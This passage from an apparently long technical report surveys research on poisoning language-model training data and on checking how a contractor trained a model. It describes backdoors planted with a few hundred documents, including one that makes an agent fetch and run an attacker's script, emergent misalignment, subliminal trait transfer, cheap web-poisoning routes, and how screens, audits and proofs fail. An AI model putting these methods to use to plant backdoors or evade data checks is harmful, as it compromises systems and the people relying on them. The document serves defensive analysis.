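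The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.007% of the smallest dataset and 0.00016% of the largest, yet the attack worked equally well on both. Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. Fine-tuning experiments in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests also gave similar results, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

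Souly and colleagues' results do not show that 250 documents can backdoor any model. Their backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to teach because any disorder counts as success. They also tested the large models straight after pretraining, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant, and they say that more complex behaviours might need more data.

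In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder behaviour, in which a trigger makes an AI agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from an attacker's website. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three further stages of clean training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 0% in all five runs. When they poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents, the attack worked on 92.7% of prompts for a model with 4 billion weights, counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. A single attempt succeeded about 51% of the time.

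The result also depended heavily on the trigger. The 92.7% was for file paths containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request, while the figure for a string of rare characters was 10.5%. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model 58.3%, so capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. The most effective planted documents read like ordinary technical writing, which makes them hard to filter out.

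Larger models were more vulnerable in this study. The attack reached 13.1% at 600 million weights and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports a similar trend for harmful fine-tuning data across 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. It is uncertain whether either trend extends to the largest commercial models, but these results give little reason to think that size protects them.

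### When clean data strengthens the poison

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, adding clean data made almost no difference to the attack. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which concerns fine-tuning, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so adding clean data weakened the attack by lowering that percentage. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found cases in which clean data makes the attack stronger.

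In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the lists, so the data contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

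More training did not explain the effect. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers. When the dataset was fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the examples poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), and nothing in the poisoned data shows which of them goes with the German trait. Let $u$ be the weight on the task and $v$ the weight on the trigger. When the clean examples differ from the poisoned ones only in lacking the trigger and the trait, training amounts to minimising

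$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + (n_c + a)\,u^2 + c\,v^2$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the tendency of fine-tuning to stay close to the original model. Since a name is a small part of a prompt, $c$ is much larger than $a$, and without clean data nearly all the weight goes to the task. The solution for the trigger is

$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(n_c + a)}$$

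With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $v \approx 0.03$ on their own and $v \approx 0.76$ with 100,000 clean ones. The task appears without German in the clean lists, so the weight has to move to the name. However, one model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, contrary to the formula's prediction.

Adding clean data also strengthened the effect of poisoning in a small classifier of handwritten digits. When trained on 500 mislabelled digits that carried a white patch, the classifier misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds. Adding 9,000 clean digits to the training data raised this to 60.5%. In a test closer to safety concerns, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a special instruction. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the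 time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

These experiments used small models, and none involved pretraining. But they undermine the practice of checking each file separately. Suppose the agency buys a file from a supplier, trains a small model on it, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The contractor then trains on a mix of that file and clean files of the same kind, and the backdoor appears. Whether a record is fit for training depends on the rest of $D$, so approving one file doesn't establish that a dataset containing it is fit.

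### Narrow bad data with broad effects

Bad data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, and also found it after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice, and it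 is also harder for a reviewer to notice.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a villainous character more active, because such a character would give bad advice, and the villain's other behaviour then appears too. They found directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to such characters. Strengthening the main one made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So the villainous characters probably come from ordinary fiction, which few quality standards would exclude.

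Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad data. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. The villainous feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the tests still detected no misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment to 0.1% in this case, but they warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

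*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed amount of bad advice does more harm when it is spread over many subjects, though only on one model. The resulting misalignment is also uneven across test questions (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026), so a short test might miss it. An agency's contractor who carelessly included a forum full of wrong benefits advice in the training data could do the same damage as a saboteur.

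### How poison enters through the web

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could poison widely used datasets in practice. Some image datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each trainer downloads the pictures separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve pictures the dataset's creators never saw. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could have used this method to replace 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for roughly $60. Detecting the swap would require a hash made when the creators compiled the list, because a trainer's own commitment would cover the replacement pictures.

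They also examined Wikipedia, where a false edit may enter a dataset if someone copies the site before editors reverse it. Souly and colleagues cite their estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one recent training corpus, so Graf and colleagues looked at reader comments, which appear on all sorts of sites. They sampled 181,857 web pages, simulated the planting of comments rather than posting any on live sites, and followed the text through an open data pipeline:

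$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker would therefore have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get poison into 250 training documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Advertisements would not work, because their text never reaches the crawler's output. However, the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents with short comments may be far too few.

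Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%, and larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, by contrast, survived later training best in the largest model. How well poison survives therefore seems to depend on the behaviour it teaches, and the agency cannot rely on a clean final stage of training to remove it.

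Documented incidents outside the laboratory are mostly cruder. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. In late 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter by marking masses of spam as legitimate, according to Google's anti-abuse team. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. Chatbots also search the web, though, so this doesn't show that the claims had entered the training data. The scarcity of confirmed backdoors in commercial language models is weak evidence that they are rare, because a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

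### Repeated training on model output

Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and later models train on it. Researchers worry about model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety in the original data. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the best-known result, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, that rare cases disappear first. For the agency, those would be the claimants with unusual circumstances, who probably need correct advice the most.

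A bell curve shows how this happens. Fit a mean and a variance to $n$ real measurements, draw $n$ artificial ones from the fitted curve, discard the old data, fit again, and repeat. With the standard maximum-likelihood fit, each round lowers the expected variance slightly:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{k+1}^2] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\sigma_k^2$$

With $n = 100$, less than 1% of the variance is left after 500 rounds. Now suppose that each round adds its artificial data to everything collected before. By round $k$ there are $kn$ measurements, and

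$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{k+1}^2] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n(k+1)^2}\Big)\,\sigma_k^2$$

The losses now shrink so fast that their total stays small. After 500 rounds, more than 99% of the first fit's variance remains, even though only about one measurement in 500 is real.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical results on generative models in which collapse is inevitable if generated data replaces the earlier data, whereas accumulating data gives long-run stability. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies models fitted to a bell curve when the trainer treats real and generated data alike, which is closer to what happens on the web. Early warnings that the web would soon ruin all future models therefore look exaggerated, since new text mostly adds to old text rather than replacing it, and trainers can keep their old crawls.

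The concern is better founded for a narrow dataset. If the contractor replaced real letters from claimants with generated ones, and later trained a new version on letters from the first model, this would be the replacement case. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated training on synthetic text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings, and says the outcome depends on how much human data remains. The agency would want to know that share, but *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the earlier studies of collapse give no way to judge a corpus without labels.

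Some trainers have language models rewrite web pages before training, which also changes the poisoning risk. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. The rewriting model can also pass on its own traits, as the German-speaking model did through lists of numbers. Reading the rewritten text may not reveal such a trait, which is another reason for the agency to ask for the history of each synthetic record.

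## What screening and certified defences can show about a dataset

Suppose the agency suspects that a stranger planted 250 poisoned documents among the contractor's million. It can check where the documents came from, search the text for oddities or examine the finished model. It can also have the contractor train the model in a way that limits the effect of a few bad documents.

### Signatures and hashes fixed at collection

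A hash computed when the contractor downloads a page exposes any later change with near certainty. Stokes and colleagues preferred hashes partly because statistical detectors produce both false alarms and misses. Their system can hash a large dataset in chunks, and a trainer can verify the data as it streams into the training run.

They also observed in 2021 that public datasets rarely came with more than an MD5 hash. MD5 is a poor choice because someone can construct two different files with the same hash, so a reviewer might approve one file while the trainer receives the other.

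The 250 planted pages would still carry valid hashes. But if the contractor recorded a signed source for every document, then once someone finds a bad page by other means, the agency can find everything else that came from the same supplier.

### Filters for duplicates and outliers

A duplicate filter removes repeated documents, such as the leaflet that 400 websites copied. It would probably miss 250 pages that share only a short trigger phrase, because the rest of each page is different.

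Outlier filters look for records that differ from the majority. One well-known method, spectral signatures, turns each record $x_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x_i)$, usually taken from inside a neural network. It subtracts the average $\bar\phi$, finds the direction $v$ along which the records vary most, and gives each record the score

$$s_i = \big((\phi(x_i) - \bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The trainer then deletes the records with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned records are a minority and all differ from the clean ones in a similar way, as they might if each contained the same strange string. It fails if the poisoned records resemble clean ones in the chosen features.

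*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences on poisoned training data for malware detectors. The poisoned files were valid Windows programs that resembled normal training files. The filters removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, but the attack succeeded between 82% and 87% of the time on average. The lowest success rate was 55%, on one detector, with a filter based on each record's loss.

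A filter doesn't have to be perfect, however. Since 100 planted documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. If a filter catches a share $t$ of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 surviving documents has to plant about

$$N = \frac{250}{1-t}$$

A filter that catches 99% raises this to 25,000 documents, which is a real obstacle. A filter that catches 6% raises it to 266.

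### Language models as reviewers

Trainers can also ask a language model to read each record and flag anything suspicious. *Phantom Transfer* tested this on fine-tuning data. On a dataset with an obvious trigger word, a language-model judge and a word-frequency filter each caught 100% of the poisoned examples. On clean data, the judge wrongly flagged 7.8% of examples and the word-frequency filter 3.6%.

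At that rate, the judge would flag 78,000 harmless documents in a clean set of a million. The contractor could delete them, because a false alarm means losing only some data. But this risks removing a disproportionate number of unusual documents, such as letters about rare benefits.

The results were much worse for data that carried a hidden preference for a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, without mentioning the target. Neither check caught more than 6% of these examples, even when the judge received a full description of the attack and its target. Both checks flagged clean examples at a similar rate, so the trainer could learn almost nothing from a flag. After the informed judge had filtered one dataset, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on it named Catholicism in 66% of answers to questions about its favourite things. Deleting a random tenth of the examples instead gave a figure of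 64%. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced it to 44%.

Four outlier filters did no better, leaving attack success rates between 30% and 82% depending on the target. But this was a harsh test, because every example in those datasets was poisoned, so the filters had no clean majority to compare with. A trainer who buys a whole file from one bad supplier could face this situation, but the agency does not, because only 250 of its million pages are bad.

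### Traits that no reader can see

Some harmful data contains nothing a reviewer would notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning; *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiments. A "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, wrote unrelated text, such as continuations of number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on these numbers sometimes picked up the obsession, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model. The German-speaking models that learned from lists of numbers in Clarke and colleagues' experiments are a related case.

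A record of which model generated the numbers would help the agency more than reading the numbers would. The effect nearly disappeared when a Qwen model was trained on GPT-4o's output, which suggests that the teacher and student usually need to share starting weights. However, the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* passed between model families, so buying data generated by an unrelated model is not a dependable safeguard.

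The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, the same file could be harmless under one training procedure and harmful under another, so inspecting the file alone could not show whether it is safe to train on.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned.

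### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

If the agency has already seen the model give a harmful answer, it can try to find the records responsible. Influence tracing estimates how the model's loss on that answer, $z'$, would change if the trainer had left out a training record $z$. For a dataset of $n$ records, the classic estimate is

$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

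where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value means that without $z$, the model would have been less likely to give the harmful answer.

The estimate assumes that training ended near a minimum of the loss, which is doubtful for large language models. Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a model with billions of weights. The estimate's error is also hard to measure, because checking it directly requires retraining the model without the record.

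Backdoors add two difficulties to tracing. An investigator who has never seen the trigger at work has no harmful answer to trace. And if 250 documents all teach the same thing, each may appear to have little influence, because removing it leaves the other 249. Tracing is probably most useful for ordinary mistakes, such as finding the page that led a model to give the wrong income limit.

### Scanning the trained model for triggers

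The agency can also look for a backdoor in the finished model, even if it never sees the data. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights, usually by comparing them with the weights of models known to be clean or poisoned. It takes little computation but works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the research programme's competitions.

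The error rates depend heavily on the kind of trigger. In one round with language models, where the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly (AUC 1.0). When the evaluators tried the same detectors on a dozen models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker triggers lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. A dozen models are too few for a precise error rate, but they show that a perfect score in a competition may not carry over to a slightly different backdoor.

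Even a successful scan may leave the agency unsure what it has found. Reese and colleagues describe a test on image models in which a program tried to draw each trigger, and 100 people then tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. When the trigger was a picture of a clownfish, 92% chose correctly, but only 5% did when it was a wood-grain texture, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

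The "natural trojans" in clean models also cause false alarms. The programme didn't cover language models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in today's large models unsolved, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

Auditors can also question a model directly. In *Phantom Transfer*, asking models about their preferences raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations of models with a constant hidden preference, compared with 30% for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

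### A proof that the data passed a test

Sun and Zhang propose a "proof of data quality" for cases where the contractor refuses to show the agency its documents. The trainer runs an agreed statistical test or cleaning method on its committed data, then proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. If the data is spread among several parties, they can compute joint statistics without showing each other their records. ZkAudit, a later system, also lets a trainer prove the results of audits on committed data.

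Let $c$ be the published commitment and $T$ the test. The proof establishes that the trainer knows a dataset $D$ and a secret random number $s$ such that

$$\mathrm{Com}(D; s) = c \quad\text{and}\quad T(D) = \text{pass}$$

This is worth having. The trainer can't skip the test, run it on a cleaner dataset or misreport the result. But the proof covers only what $T$ measures. If a poisoned dataset passes $T$, then the statement is true, and a complete protocol has to accept the proof. Suppose a share $\beta$ of poisoned datasets pass the test, and let $\varepsilon$ be the small chance of forging a proof for a dataset that fails. Then

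$$\beta \;\le\; \Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{poisoned}) \;\le\; \beta + (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon$$

Better cryptography can reduce $\varepsilon$ to almost zero but does not change $\beta$. If $T$ were the word-frequency filter from *Phantom Transfer*, even a flawless proof would not reveal the hidden preferences that the filter misses.

Sun and Zhang overstate their result in the abstract, where they promise a proof that the dataset "is free from poisoning attacks". Their paper discusses data quality in one paragraph and doesn't name a particular test. They measure only membership proofs, so the paper provides no evidence about what resources a quality proof would need or how much poison it would catch.

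A zero-knowledge protocol also keeps outsiders from reading the data, so no outside reviewer can notice something strange that nobody thought to test for. And since the trainer knows $T$, a dishonest one can run it privately and adjust the dataset until it passes.

The agency could reduce both problems by reading a random sample of documents, chosen after the contractor has committed to the dataset. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 12,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading that many documents is a lot of work, and it helps only if the reviewer recognises a poisoned document.

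### Voting among separately trained models

Certified defences don't try to find the poison. They limit how much a given number of bad records can change the model's answers, whatever those records contain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the standard method:

1. Use a hash of each record to assign it to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of records.
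3. Give every model each new question, and return the answer with the most votes.

An added record goes into only one part, so it affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The same is true of a removed record. If the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result survives any

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

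additions or removals, where $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With a lead of 18 votes, eight changes leave a lead of at least two. A ninth could produce a tie.

Editing an existing record can count as two changes, because the edited version has a new hash and may move to another part. A lead of 18 then guarantees safety against only four edits. If the contractor assigned pages to parts by web address instead of content, an edited page would stay in the same part, so each edit would affect only one vote.

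The guarantee holds even if the agency's data already contains up to $\rho$ planted records, so the vote must still match the one that the clean data would have produced. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also applies to backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without the poison.

The price is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 pictures. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which the vote was still both correct and guaranteed for half of the test pictures:

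| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among weak models can remain correct despite a large attack. For CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into more parts weakened the guarantee because the individual models became too inaccurate to produce consistent votes. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half of the pictures even without an attack.

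The number of parts also limits the guarantee, since $\rho$ cannot exceed $k/2$. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested a vote among only five models. Such a vote can guarantee safety against at most two changes, so this defence's failure isn't surprising.

An answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes to be guaranteed against 250 planted documents. The contractor would therefore have to train at least 501 models, each on about 2,000 of the million documents, and with exactly 501 they would all have to agree. With 1,000 models, each would learn from 1,000 documents, and at least 751 would have to agree if all the others voted for the same alternative.

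Splitting the dataset is even less practical for pretraining. The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens. Splitting it 501 ways would leave about 520 million tokens for each model, around a seventeenth of what Choi and colleagues used for their small GPT-2. The contractor would also have to run all 501 models to answer each question.

According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If that factor is large, the gap could matter in practice.

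### What newer certificates achieve

Levine and Feizi's guarantee assumes that one bad record is always enough to change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, compute how many wrong labels each model can tolerate. Suppose ten models vote nine to one, and changing any model's vote takes at least 40 wrong labels. An attacker has to change four votes to force a tie, which takes at least 160 wrong labels, compared with four under Levine and Feizi's assumption.

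On CIFAR-10, ten parts analysed this way tolerated up to 26.5% more wrong labels, at the median, than 1,000 parts under the older method. But the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width and covers only changes to labels, so it would not help the agency with planted web pages.

Voting is also awkward for models that write text, because two models can give the same advice in different words. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) has the models vote on each token or on short phrases. It also distinguishes a guarantee that the output won't change from a guarantee that a particular harmful output won't appear. The second is usually easier to obtain. Suppose 20 models split 12 to 8 between two harmless words. Changing two votes could produce a tie, but an attacker would have to change at least seven to make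 a harmful word with no votes win.

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained models on them to vote on the right software tool for each request. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to change the chosen tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

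This is impressive for models that each saw only 100 examples, and possible because they had already learned language during pretraining. But 250 planted examples would fall just outside the median guarantee. More seriously, all 500 models started from the same pretrained model. If the planted documents were in its pretraining data, all of them could have the same backdoor and might vote the same way.

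The guarantees were weaker for longer text. When data on which answers people prefer was split into 20 parts, basic voting could guarantee that on average about six tokens would stay unchanged if one example was altered, and less than one token if nine were. Actual attacks did less damage than these worst cases allow. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the highest attack success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting reduced it to 5.7%.

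Other researchers certify a single model trained in the ordinary way, which would avoid splitting the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes bounds on how far poisoned records could have moved the weights. These bounds are sound but may be too loose to certify a safe model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that such bounds can become useless within a few training steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes the looseness by solving an exact optimisation problem, but such problems grow quickly. An earlier exact method for wrong labels was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

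### What a clean result justifies believing

The more reliably a screen detects a kind of poison, the more a clean result should lower the agency's suspicion of it. Suppose the agency starts with a 5% suspicion of an obvious trigger and a separate 5% suspicion of covert poison, and ignores the chance that both are present. Its screen detects obvious triggers 99% of the time and covert poison 6% of the time, and always passes clean data. After a clean result, the probability of an obvious trigger falls to about 0.05%, while the probability of covert poison falls only to 4.96%.

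The agency may therefore believe that the dataset probably doesn't contain the patterns the screen can detect, but only for the version the contractor committed to. That belief should also be based on a screen of the final mixture, given Clarke and colleagues' results on adding clean data.

A certificate justifies more confidence than screening does, but only about whether a limited change to the dataset could change an answer. If 1,000 models vote on a claimant's question and the leading answer is 502 votes ahead, then adding or removing any 250 documents would not have changed the answer. The answer can still be wrong, for example if thousands of web pages repeat last year's income limit and most of the models learn it.

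## How a trainer can depart from the prescribed procedure

Screening and certificates apply only to the dataset the contractor declares, so they can't help if the contractor declares one million clean documents and then trains on something else, or trains on them in a way the agency never agreed to.

A departure is any difference between the run that produced the weights and the run that the trainer declared. If the trainer declared $W = A(D; r)$, what really happened may have been

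$$W = E\big(A'(D'; r')\big)$$

where $A'$, $D'$ and $r'$ are the procedure, data and randomness that the trainer actually used, and $E$ is any edit it made to the weights afterwards. The trainer followed the procedure if all three match the declaration, $E$ changes nothing, and it drew $r$ in the prescribed way. The condition about drawing $r$ is needed because a trainer can declare its random numbers truthfully after choosing them for a purpose.

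A trainer can depart from a procedure only if the parties agreed on one. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) assume that the trainer and verifier agree on the network's structure, the number of steps, the optimisation method and the learning rates before training. If such an agreement doesn't also fix the source of randomness, the trainer can choose it without breaking any rule.

Liu and Sharma define a departure one step at a time. A step starts from the weights $\theta_i$, the optimiser's state $s_i$ (running averages that many training methods keep) and a batch of data $d_i$. If $f$ is the agreed update, the step is invalid when

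$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) \neq f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

A trainer can depart from the procedure even if every step is valid, by picking a convenient $\theta_0$ or delivering weights that differ from the result of the last step. Liu and Sharma therefore also give the verifier the starting state and check that the delivered weights appear in the log.

| Departure | Part altered | Possible motive | Trace in the training record |
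|---|---|---|---|
| Data addition | $D$ | Use forbidden data or plant a backdoor | Weights move too far between two checkpoints |
| Data subtraction | $D$ | Save computing or skip required data | No sign that the model has just learned the skipped records |
| Reordering | $r$ | Spoil or steer what the model learns | The model learns records at the wrong time |
| Changed loss, learning rate or architecture | $A$ | Add a hidden goal or disguise another departure | Repeating a step gives different weights |
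| Chosen starting point or seed | $r$ | Hide an earlier model or plant a backdoor | None in the steps, but the start may not match the agreed seed |
| Weights edited afterwards | $E$ | Plant a backdoor without retraining | A gap between the last checkpoint and the delivered weights |
| Two runs reported as one | $A$ and $D$ | Hide the data behind the later part | A jump between two neighbouring checkpoints |

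### Adding or leaving out data

Data subtraction means training on only part of the declared dataset ($D' \subsetneq D$), and data addition means training on all of it plus other data ($D' \supsetneq D$). A trainer can also do both at once by swapping one dataset for another, which is the threat Namazi and colleagues considered.

Saving money is an obvious motive for subtraction, but the motive for addition can be to avoid oversight. Choi and colleagues mention a trainer who under-reports its data to stay below the amount of training at which oversight begins. Another might hide text about cyberattacks so that nobody examines whether the model can carry them out.

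Adding undeclared records is much harder to detect than leaving out declared ones. The verifier can check whether the model's loss on the declared records fell when the model supposedly trained on them, but it can't do this for extra records because it doesn't know what they are. Liu and Sharma similarly object that methods that look for signs of learning can't rule out additional poisoned data, even if they find those signs for all the declared data.

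The verifier can instead look for indirect effects of extra training, which usually moves the weights further than expected between two checkpoints. The trainer could hide the extra movement by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but the verifier can test whether declared records were skipped.

A trainer may not need to hide a small addition of data. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit into a single batch of Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run. Adding them between two checkpoints of that run would increase the data in that interval by less than 0.1%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions, and so can't yet expose copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

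### Changing the order of clean data

A trainer can use exactly the declared records and still change what the model learns, because the result of training depends on their order. Take two steps from weights $W_0$, with loss $L_1$ on the first batch and $L_2$ on the second. To a good approximation,

$$W_2 \approx W_0 - \eta\,(\nabla L_1 + \nabla L_2) + \eta^2\, \nabla^2 L_2\, \nabla L_1$$

with every derivative taken at $W_0$. Swapping the batches leaves the middle term alone but turns the last one into $\eta^2\, \nabla^2 L_1\, \nabla L_2$. The learning rate $\eta$ is small, so one swap hardly matters, but a training run contains thousands of steps.

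*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a hostile ordering of the training data can damage a model. Reordering whole batches lowered accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, and from 75.6% to between 51% and 54% on CIFAR-100. It barely affected a classifier of news articles. When images were also moved between batches, the image models did no better than guessing for almost all of the training run.

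An attacker could plant a backdoor using only clean, correctly labelled pictures, by choosing which ones went into a batch. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker could see the model and 68% when they couldn't, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. Results varied a lot between runs.

Shumailov and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into the storage system or data pipeline, so the trainer may be the victim. A dishonest trainer already controls the pipeline and doesn't need to break in. Training methods assume that batches are random samples, but they note that in practice this is "rarely tested or enforced".

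### Changed settings, edited weights and joined runs

The contractor could add a term to the loss that rewards answers recommending its own paid advice service. The declared documents and number of steps would be correct, but repeating any of the altered steps with the agreed loss would give different weights. Repeating steps can reveal a changed learning rate in the same way. Choi and colleagues suggest that a trainer might temporarily lower the rate to reduce the extra movement of the weights caused by undeclared data, though they did not test this. A changed architecture often shows in the number and size of the weight arrays, but added code may have no weights of its own.

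The contractor can edit the finished weights without any further training. The agency can discover an edit by comparing the delivered weights with the last checkpoint. If the contractor has replaced that checkpoint too, the agency would have to repeat the final stretch of training, and it could miss an edit small enough to fall within the tolerance it allows for hardware noise. Choi and colleagues list small edits among the attacks their checks miss.

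A trainer can also join two runs by reporting the first part of an honest run, followed by the later part of a run that used undeclared data. The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the data declared before it. The trainer could insert invented checkpoints that blend the weights on either side, so that no single jump looks large. However, blending weights doesn't teach the model anything about the records the trainer claims to have used at that point. Choi and colleagues detected both versions in small experiments.

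### Where poisoning ends and a departure begins

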